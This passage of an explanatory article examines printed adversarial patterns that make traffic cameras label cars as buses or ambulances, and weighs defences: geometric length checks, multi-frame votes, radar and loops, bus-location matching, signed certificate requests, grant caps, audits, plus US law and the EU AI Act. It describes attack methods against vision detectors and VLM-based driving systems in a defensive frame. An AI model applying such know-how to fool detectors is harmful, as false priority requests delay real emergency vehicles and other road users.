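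Suppose the camera is at height *h* above a level road and a vehicle of height *H* drives straight towards it. The bottom of its box is where the front of the vehicle meets the road, at an angle *a* below the horizontal. The top of the box is usually the rear edge of the roof, at a smaller angle *b*. The vehicle's length is then:

length = (*h* − *H*) / tan *b* − *h* / tan *a*

For example, a camera is mounted 8 metres up, and the front of a car is 20 metres away. If the car is treated as a simple block 1.5 metres high and 4.5 metres long, its bounding box runs from 21.8 to 14.9 degrees below the horizontal. If the detector labels the car a bus, the software can put a bus's height of 3 metres into the formula, which gives a length of about −1.2 metres. No bus could produce that box, so the software can reject the label. A real 12-metre bus in the same place would span nearly twice the angle,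 from 21.8 to 8.9 degrees.

The check becomes less accurate with distance. For a bus 50 metres away, in an image shrunk to 640 pixels across, a one-pixel error at the top of the box changes the estimated length by about 1.4 metres. This is still accurate enough to tell most cars from full-size buses, provided the box fits the vehicle well. The calculation takes almost no computing time.

Requiring a bus to be at least 8 metres long would exclude ordinary cars but also minibuses, so a city that runs minibuses would need a lower limit. The check would not prevent a long truck from being classified as a bus. It could also fail in a queue if the detector drew one box around two cars.

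The check also assumes that the pattern changes the label but not the box. That was probably true of the patterns made by Shapira and colleagues, whose program worked on candidate boxes that closely overlapped the car. An adaptive attacker might try to stretch the box as well. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage that made a self-driving system's estimates of a vehicle's position shift smoothly as the viewing angle changed, until the system braked unnecessarily. The false movement was steady enough that the tracker did not filter it out.

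A fixed camera's software can also find a vehicle's outline without using the object detector. It stores a picture of the empty road and marks every pixel that differs from it, much as older video detection did. A flat print on the vehicle does not change this outline, but shadows and headlight beams can stretch it, so the method would need testing at night and in low sun.

### Double detections and changing labels

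Double detections, in which the detector reports the same vehicle as both car and bus, could also reveal a false bus. At the 7.5% rate measured on the toy cars, they would occur about six times in 80 frames, and the three-model pattern produced them several times as often. A signal could deny priority to any vehicle with more than a few double detections.

That rule is practical only if the detector rarely reports double detections when there is no attack. YOLOv3 reported them for 40.6% of cars carrying a random print, so the rule might be useless on that model. A city would first need to count double detections on ordinary cars and real buses. Newer detectors that do not use non-maximum suppression may produce few double detections, which would fix the fault but also remove the sign of an attack that the rule relies on.

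A label that changes as the vehicle approaches can also indicate an attack. The pattern covers very few pixels when the car is far away, so the detector may report a car at 60 metres and a bus at 20. In the outdoor test by Wu and colleagues, the pattern on the stop sign had no effect on the undefended detector between 20 and 12 metres, but succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres. In *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024), a language model examined seven frames of driving data in which the label of a stop sign changed to a speed limit sign in the fourth frame. The model treated the change as a sign of an attack.

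Real buses can change label too, since a distant bus seen from the front may look like a truck. A signal that refused every vehicle whose label had changed would therefore refuse some real buses. A narrower rule would refuse only vehicles that the detector had confidently labelled as cars for at least a second before labelling them as buses. An attacker could respond with a larger print that takes effect farther away.

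### A vote over 80 frames

The simplest use of video is to classify each vehicle by a vote over many frames. For example, the software could follow a vehicle for 80 frames and grant bus priority only if it labels the vehicle "bus" in at least 64 of them (80%).

A pattern that works in 95.9% of frames would produce about 77 bus frames and pass the vote, while one that works in 56.9% would produce about 46 and fail. The 95.9% rate comes from a printed pattern on toy cars. The 56.9% rate comes from a different pattern, pasted into road video and tested on an unfamiliar detector, Faster R-CNN. Nobody has measured how the toy-car print performs on an unfamiliar detector, so these rates don't show whether voting protects a city whose detector the attacker does not have.

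The lower rate is also an average over many cars, so the result of the vote depends on how the successes are spread among them. If every frame were an independent trial with a 56.9% chance of success, about one approach in 85,000 would reach 64 bus frames. At the other extreme, the pattern might work steadily on some cars and never on others. Up to 71% of approaches could then pass the vote, because the average would still be 56.9% if 71% of cars produced 64 bus frames each and the rest produced none.

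Errors fall between these extremes because they come in clusters. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that a patch's effect on driving systems that use vision-language models typically lasted six to eight frames in a row, and concluded that requiring three to five frames to agree would not stop it. An 80-frame vote is much stricter, but it cannot filter out a steady error, and Shapira and colleagues aimed to make their pattern work consistently as a car approached.

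A strict vote can also reject real buses. If the detector recognises a real bus in 80% of frames, the expected count is exactly 64 out of 80, and about half of all buses would fail. Collecting 80 frames also took three or four seconds in the toy-car videos. A bus at 50 km/h travels about 40 to 55 metres in that time, or roughly half the range of a camera that recognises vehicles from 100 metres away.

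The length check can work even when a pattern consistently fools the classifier, because the car is still 4.5 metres long. Accurate length measurements from a few frames could be enough to reject the false classification.

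## Checks outside the camera, and the rules that require them

A length check can reject a car that registers as a bus, but not a private coach. To tell a coach from a city bus, a city can compare the request with dispatch or bus-location data, or require the vehicle to send a signed message. A second sensor is simpler to add, but it can only confirm the type of vehicle.

### A second sensor

Radar, lidar and wire loops do not measure colour, so a printed pattern has no direct effect on them.

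Loops are the cheapest option where a city already has them in the road. Two loops a known distance apart give a vehicle's speed, and the time the vehicle spends over one of them then gives its length:

length = speed × time over the loop − length of the loop

At 10 metres a second (36 km/h), a 4.5-metre car covers a 2-metre loop for 0.65 seconds and a 12-metre bus covers it for 1.4 seconds. The formula assumes a steady speed. If the car braked to 5 metres a second just after the system measured its speed, it would cover the loop for 1.3 seconds and appear to be 11 metres long. Measuring the speed again as the vehicle leaves the loops would reveal the braking.

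Radar sorts reflections by distance. With a bandwidth of 250 MHz, it can separate two reflections about 0.6 metres apart, which is enough to tell a car from a bus by length. But the front of a bus can block the radar's view of its rear, so a radar facing the traffic may not measure the whole length.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and builds a vehicle's shape from the points they hit. With pulses 0.2 degrees apart, the points on a vehicle 50 metres away are about 17 centimetres apart, so a car 1.5 metres high gets about 9 rows of points and a bus 3 metres high about 17. Heavy rain and fog reduce the number of pulses that return.

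For ambulances, a microphone can detect the siren. In the earlier example, the camera made 19 correct detections of emergency vehicles and about 100 false ones. Suppose a microphone picks up a siren during 95% of the correct detections and, by chance, during 1% of the false ones. If the traffic signal requires both a camera detection and a siren, about 18 correct detections and one false one remain, so the share that are correct rises from 16% to 95%. However, the system misses about one more emergency vehicle in every 20.

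That calculation treats the two sensors' errors as independent. They would not be independent if the microphone could not tell where a sound came from, because the siren of a real ambulance on the cross street would then confirm a false detection on this approach, just when the real ambulance needed the green light. A recorded siren would also defeat the check, although a driver who used one with a printed pattern would attract a lot of attention.

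The rule for combining sensors matters as much as the sensors do. If the software classifies a vehicle as a bus when either the camera or the radar detects one, the second sensor gives an attacker another way to get a false classification accepted. Adding a sensor makes deception harder only if the software requires both to agree.

### Matching the request to a real journey

Many bus operators publish the positions of their buses for passenger apps. When a camera detects a bus, the signal system could check whether a city bus is due on that approach at about that time and ignore the detection if none is. This check would exclude private coaches as well as cars carrying a pattern that makes the camera system classify them as buses.

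The match can't be exact, because a bus that sends its position every 20 seconds and travels at 36 km/h moves 200 metres between updates. Suppose the city accepts any camera report within 30 seconds of a bus's predicted arrival, and a bus comes every ten minutes. That window covers one minute in ten, so about 10% of false buses arriving at random moments would pass. A driver could raise that share by following a real bus, but would gain little, since the signal would be holding the green for that bus anyway.

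A city with good location data may not need the camera to give buses priority. In Orange County's trial, cloud software sent priority requests from location data alone. The camera can still help with timing, because it shows when the bus actually reaches the junction, while a prediction can be wrong by the time the bus spends at a stop. A system with both can use location data to confirm that a bus is due and the camera to time the signal's response.

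Location data can also show whether a bus is late. Miovision's *Traffic Signal Preemption for Cities That Can’t Afford to Slow Down* describes bus priority that uses timetables and live positions in GTFS, the common data format for public transport. The same product can check an emergency vehicle's "active dispatch status", meaning whether it is on a call, before giving it a green light.

Of the evidence discussed so far, only dispatch status would let the system refuse a request from an ambulance driving home empty. It would also have settled the dispute in Las Vegas over whether police officers were using their emitters without a call. However, dispatch records can be late or incomplete. An officer who sees a crash may set off before anyone has entered it in the system, and an ambulance from the next county may appear only in that county's records. For emergency vehicles, it may be safer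 to grant a request that has no matching call and review it the next day, if something other than a camera has identified the vehicle.

### A signed request, step by step

A digital signature lets the junction check who sent a request without trusting the vehicle's appearance. In Ann Arbor, Michigan, the project that UMTRI announced covers 12 junctions and ten fire department vehicles with on-board radio units. Its authorisation uses SCMS, the Security Credential Management System, an American scheme for issuing certificates to connected vehicles. The announcement does not set out the individual checks, but certificates of this kind carry permissions, an area and an expiry date, so a request works roughly like this:

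1. **Certificate.** The radio unit creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to a certificate authority. The authority confirms that the unit belongs to a fire engine and issues a signed certificate, which lists the public key, what the holder may ask for, where, and until when.
2. **Request.** When the fire engine sets off on a call, its unit sends a message with its position, the approach it is using, its expected arrival and the current time. It signs the message with the private key and attaches the certificate.
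3. **Checks.** Equipment at the junction uses the public key to confirm that the certificate's holder signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. It then confirms that a trusted authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it, that the certificate permits preemption at this place and date, and that the message is only moments old.
4. **Decision.** A valid signature makes the request genuine, but the controller still decides what to do with it. It ranks the request against others, finishes any interval that it may not shorten, and runs the yellow before giving the green.
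5. **Log.** The system records who asked, when, from which approach and what the signal did. Ann Arbor's system logs all its activity for later analysis.

The checks give different results for different senders:

| Sender | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Car with a bus pattern | Refused | It has no certificate and no private key |
| Person replaying a recorded request | Refused | The time in the message is too old |
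| City bus asking for preemption | Refused | Its certificate permits only priority |
| Retired fire engine with its old radio | Refused | The authority has revoked the certificate or let it expire |
| Fire engine from the next town | Depends | The junction must trust the issuer, and the certificate must cover the area |
| Thief with a radio nobody has reported missing | Accepted | Every check succeeds |
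| Ambulance driving home empty | Accepted, if the crew sends a request | The certificate shows its role, not whether it has a call |

The last two rows show the limits of authentication, which proves that a request came from an entitled party's equipment, but not that the right person is using it or has a good reason for the request.

A message with a valid signature can still be false, which Chen and colleagues exploited in their congestion attack. In *MIRAGE*, Ka, Yeke and colleagues (2026) studied the same weakness in the messages that warn following vehicles of hard braking. A compromised vehicle with valid credentials can broadcast a false warning and make the cars behind it brake unnecessarily. General plausibility checks miss such an attack if the false positions and speeds are consistent with one another.

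One proposed check examines a vehicle's behaviour only after a braking warning. It tests whether the vehicle's later positions fit a car that really braked, and whether those positions freeze after the attack. In simulation it reached an F1 score of 0.922, where 1 would mean catching every false warning without a false alarm.

A junction has a simpler check. If a signed message places a fire engine 80 metres away and neither camera nor radar finds a large vehicle there, either the message or the sensors are wrong. Because the camera only confirms a request, an attacker would need both the credentials to sign the message and a vehicle that looked right, in the same place at the same time, to get a green light.

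### Detroit's cloud pilot

Detroit is testing a system that sends requests through the cloud and needs little new equipment. The city's *Notice to Proceed* (2026), dated 8 May, allowed the pilot to run for 180 days. Its *Detroit Fire Department EVP Pilot* (2026) describes a 90-day trial in the Corktown neighbourhood using technology from Miovision and HAAS Alert. CBS News reported the launch in September (*Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic*, 2026).

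According to the City of Detroit, all of the fire department's vehicles already carried HAAS Alert equipment, which warns nearby drivers that an emergency vehicle is coming. In the pilot, this equipment supplies the vehicle's data, the companies' cloud services authenticate and process the request, and Miovision's service passes it to the signal controller.

Miovision's *Risk Assessment to Pilot Opticom Cloud EVP Platform for Detroit Fire Department* (2026) lists four risks. It rates each for likelihood and impact on five-point scales and multiplies the two ratings, so the highest possible score is 25.

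| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Planned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication or cloud outage | 2 | 1 | 2 | Signals return to normal timing |
| Stuck call | 2 | 1 | 2 | Requests expire after a set time |
| Conflicting calls | 3 | 1 | 3 | First come, first served, with priority tiers |
| Missing timing plans for preemption | 4 | 1 | 4 | The city's traffic engineers add the plans |

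Miovision's list of risks does not include forged requests, possibly because the document covers the running of a short pilot and its introduction already states that the system will authenticate requests. But Miovision listed other risks that also have a planned response. Authentication should make a forged request less likely but not impossible, and listing the risk would have prompted someone to ask what happens if a password is stolen or an account is compromised.

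The impact ratings are also questionable. All four are 1, the lowest value, labelled "negligible". This is hard to accept for conflicting calls, because one of two emergency vehicles has to wait. Under a first-come rule within the same tier, a forged fire engine whose request came first would hold up a real one.

A theft would affect Ann Arbor and Detroit differently. If the system checks a radio's position, a stolen radio is useful only near a junction. Someone who took over a cloud service account might be able to send requests to many junctions from anywhere, as the researchers who faked Dutch cyclists did. But a cloud service can block a compromised account for the whole city at once, whereas every junction has to be notified that a radio's certificate is no longer valid.

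### What confirmation costs

Equipment is the most visible cost. At the older American figures of $50 to $2,500 per bus, equipping a fleet of 200 would cost between $10,000 and $500,000, not including any work at the junctions. Detroit avoids most of this cost by reusing hardware it had already paid for, for another purpose.

Roadside equipment also needs years of maintenance. Harris County, Texas, installed its first preemption system in 2007. In 2017 Hurricane Harvey caused water damage at about a quarter of the county's junctions, according to Firehouse's *Miovision, Harris County, TX, Emergency Service Districts to Upgrade 437 Intersections*. The system had no central monitoring, and organisations with limited resources had to do all the maintenance. Miovision (2026) announced in June that seven emergency service districts had signed a 12-year agreement covering 437 junctions. Small agencies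 may find that kind of commitment harder to afford than the devices.

Another difficulty is that fire engines cross town boundaries to help at large fires, and Lynnwood's coded receivers shut out its neighbours' vehicles as well as illicit transmitters. Miovision advertises that vehicles from neighbouring agencies can use its system without separate hardware agreements. That works if the neighbours buy compatible technology. A shared certificate authority is a more general solution because any junction that trusts the authority can check a vehicle it has not encountered before, but the towns have to agree on who may issue certificates and for which roles.

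Operators choosing how long a certificate lasts have to weigh theft against failed renewals. If certificates expire after a week, a thief can use a stolen one for at most a week, even at a junction that never receives the list of revoked certificates. But a fire engine that can't renew its certificate, perhaps because a storm has brought down the network, will lose preemption within a week.

In Detroit, signals return to normal timing during an outage. This is the right response to the risk of forgery, because nobody can get a green light by cutting the connection. However, ambulances must cross junctions without preemption until the outage ends.

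Old equipment can leave a junction open to unauthorised requests despite these protections. Miovision's system can accept cloud, GPS and infrared requests at the same junction, so that a city can modernise in stages. If such a junction still accepts uncoded infrared flashes, like those of the home-made emitter in Jalopnik's *How To Turn Red Lights Green*, authenticating the cloud requests does not stop an attacker with an emitter.

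### The case for relying on the camera alone

Camera-based priority requires no equipment on the bus, so from the first day it can work for a hired replacement bus, a bus from the next town or a fleet divided among dozens of small private operators with no common tracking system. It can also give priority to cyclists and goods vehicles, most of which will never carry a transmitter. It uses no credentials that could be stolen, and if the software runs at the roadside, priority continues when the cloud connection fails.

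The risk is also small because a vehicle misclassified as a bus delays other drivers only briefly, and the attack has not been shown to work on real streets. A city that put off bus priority for years until it could afford to equip every vehicle would certainly leave bus passengers worse off, to prevent an attack that may never happen.

This is a good argument for short extensions of a green light, and a city without bus-location data could reasonably accept it. It is weaker where buses already report their positions, because the city can check most requests against that data without adding equipment to the vehicles. It fails for preemption, where a false call can do much more harm and ordinary errors could outnumber the real calls.

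### Limits that hold when a check fails

A city can also limit the effect of any request, which helps against attacks nobody has thought of yet. The most useful limit is to let a camera-reported class extend a green light but never trigger preemption. A car classified as an ambulance would then gain at most the longer green that a bus gets.

Requests should expire after a set time, as Detroit's do, in case a parked coach or a software fault keeps a "bus" in the detection zone. The system should then not accept another request until the vehicle has left.

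A cap on repeated grants limits the green time that false bus detections can add, however many there are. California's rule allows one grant every other cycle, so a junction with a 90-second cycle can give at most 20 extensions an hour. At 10 seconds each, they add up to 200 seconds, or less than 6% of the hour.

Under the cap, if a false bus uses the grant, a real bus in the next cycle has to wait. A city could avoid this by keeping a separate allowance for buses confirmed by location data or a signed message, so that they can get priority even when an unconfirmed bus has just had it.

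Logs make it possible to find a cheat afterwards, but simple totals are not enough. If a timetable has 120 buses a day on one approach, a commuter whose car registers as a bus once each weekday adds less than 1% to the count, which late and cancelled buses would easily hide.

Comparing each grant with the buses' recorded positions works much better. Suppose the camera also mistakes ten trucks a day for buses, at random times over 16 hours. Over 20 weekdays, the trucks would cause about 200 grants with no matching bus, and the commuter would cause 20. About one of the trucks' 200 grants would fall in any particular five-minute period. If the commuter always passes between 8:10 and 8:15, that period would contain about 21 unmatched grants. An engineer could then look at the video for those minutes, if the city keeps it.

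Longmont's engineers caught the man with the infrared emitter in much the same way. Like their method, an audit would be weak against drivers who cheat rarely. The city would also learn which trucks its camera misreads, so an audit is worth doing even where nobody suspects cheating.

### Is a printed pattern a "transmitter"?

American federal law punishes people who change traffic signals without authority, but Congress wrote the offence with infrared emitters in mind. Section 39 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, added in August 2005, applies to a "traffic signal preemption transmitter", and a printed sheet doesn't transmit anything in the ordinary sense of the word.

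The statute, however, defines a transmitter very broadly, as "any mechanism that can change or alter a traffic signal's phase time or sequence". A pattern that makes a controller hold a green light for ten more seconds alters the phase time. This is true even though the driver gains only priority, because the definition does not require the signal to leave its normal plan.

A defence lawyer would reply that paper is not a mechanism and that the camera and the controller changed the lights. The second argument is weak because an infrared emitter does not change the lights directly either; it sends a signal, and the city's own equipment responds. The first is stronger because courts often consider the ordinary meaning of a defined term when its definition is unclear, and in criminal cases they may resolve a real doubt in the defendant's favour.

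The definition is also too broad if read literally, because it covers pedestrian push buttons and any car that drives over a loop, both of which can change a phase time. The offence of use requires "unauthorized use", which protects people who press the button or drive normally, but a court might still read "mechanism" more narrowly to exclude ordinary cars.

A prosecutor would have a serious but not certain argument against someone who deliberately used a working pattern. Because the section uses the word "can", the prosecution would have to show that this pattern was able to change this kind of signal, and there is little evidence of this from real streets. A driver who tried a useless pattern might have committed no offence under this section.

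Selling a transmitter is an offence only if the seller acted "knowingly", but the offence of using one does not include that word. Read literally, the second offence might cover the driver of a striped delivery van that a camera mistakes for an ambulance. A conviction in that case is very unlikely, because courts generally read some guilty knowledge into criminal statutes.

The law punishes sellers with up to a year in prison, compared with six months for users. If patterns ever became a product, prosecuting sellers would be more useful than prosecuting drivers, because one seller could supply many drivers. The law exempts classroom and instructional use, which would cover a demonstration to students but perhaps not a researcher's test on a public road.

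None of this requires a city to check anything. The section penalizes the person who sends a false request, but a city may still install a signal that acts on the request without verifying it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law places duties on the system's suppliers and operators. The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that can qualify, including AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic.

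It is uncertain whether a camera that gives buses priority falls into this class, but examples in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) suggest that it does. One high-risk example is a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. Another is a system that can prioritise certain road users, which the Commission considers high-risk for reasons that include gridlock and obstructed ambulances. A system that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is not high-risk, so most cameras that only collect data would fall outside the class.

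Yet the same draft excludes systems that only optimise performance, and saving a bus a few seconds looks very much like optimisation. Under the draft, assessors should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A supplier could cite the conflict monitor, but it is only a partial backup because it doesn't prevent an ambulance from being delayed or preemption from cutting short a pedestrian's crossing time.

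The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the definition in July 2026. Under the regulation, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The preamble excludes systems intended solely for service efficiency or convenience. That exclusion helps a supplier who sells a camera only for bus priority. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and a camera that could trigger preemption would fit that description much better.

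The Commission published its draft guidelines in May, before the new definition became law. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) describes them as non-binding, with a final version expected by the end of 2026. Suppliers should not treat the traffic-light examples as settled until the final version is published.

As a further condition, the draft treats a road traffic system as high-risk only if a member state has designated its operator as a critical entity under a separate directive on essential services. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* concludes that the same system falls outside the rules when an undesignated body uses it. The law might therefore require protection against manipulation in only one of two neighbouring cities that use identical cameras.

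The traffic industry had asked for a narrow definition of high-risk systems. ERTICO (2023), a European partnership for intelligent transport, argued that a system should count as high-risk only if its malfunction would seriously threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. It wanted assessors to consider how many people a failure affects, for how long and over how large an area. By that test, a detector that mistook another vehicle for a bus at one junction would probably not qualify, but one that made the same error at every junction in a city might.

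Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The attacks that suppliers must address, where appropriate, include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. A printed bus pattern is a clear example. However, the article does not set a maximum success rate for attacks, so a supplier could meet it with a well-tested defence or, less convincingly, with a weak one that looked adequate against old patterns.

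Suppliers may also be able to show compliance through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The July regulation repeats a rule that a product meeting the Act counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. A buyer would need to read the declaration closely, because good passwords and prompt software updates don't prevent a pattern on a car bonnet from causing a misclassification.

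### When the European duties begin

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026) gives traffic management infrastructure as an example of a system covered by the new date.

A supplier that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before that date can keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, which include most traffic signals, this grace period ends on 2 August 2030. A city could therefore install a camera in 2029 that the Act did not require anyone to test against adversarial examples.

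A significant change in design ends the exemption early. For cameras that now only count vehicles, a software update that lets them give priority by class might be such a change, but the regulation does not address that case.

### What buyers have to ask for themselves

American cities cannot rely on an equivalent duty. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. Under this taxonomy, a bus pattern is an evasion attack because it manipulates the input to a trained model. Buyers and suppliers can use it as a common vocabulary, but the taxonomy is voluntary and contains no test that a traffic camera must pass.

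Signal standards mostly address failures other than vehicle misclassification. NEMA TS 2, an American standard for signal cabinets, includes requirements for heat, voltage and the conflict monitor. NTCIP 1211 governs the format of priority requests, but a correctly formatted request can still come from a car that the camera has misclassified as a bus.

Buyers can use their contracts to fill the gap. According to the European draft, operators may demand high-risk compliance from a supplier without disclosing whether they are designated critical entities. For bus priority, a useful contract would require the supplier to report how many other vehicles its detector labels as buses, and to test the detector with patterns computed on the supplier's private model. It would also specify whether a camera's label can place a priority request without confirmation, and give the city access to all logged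 requests, including refused ones.
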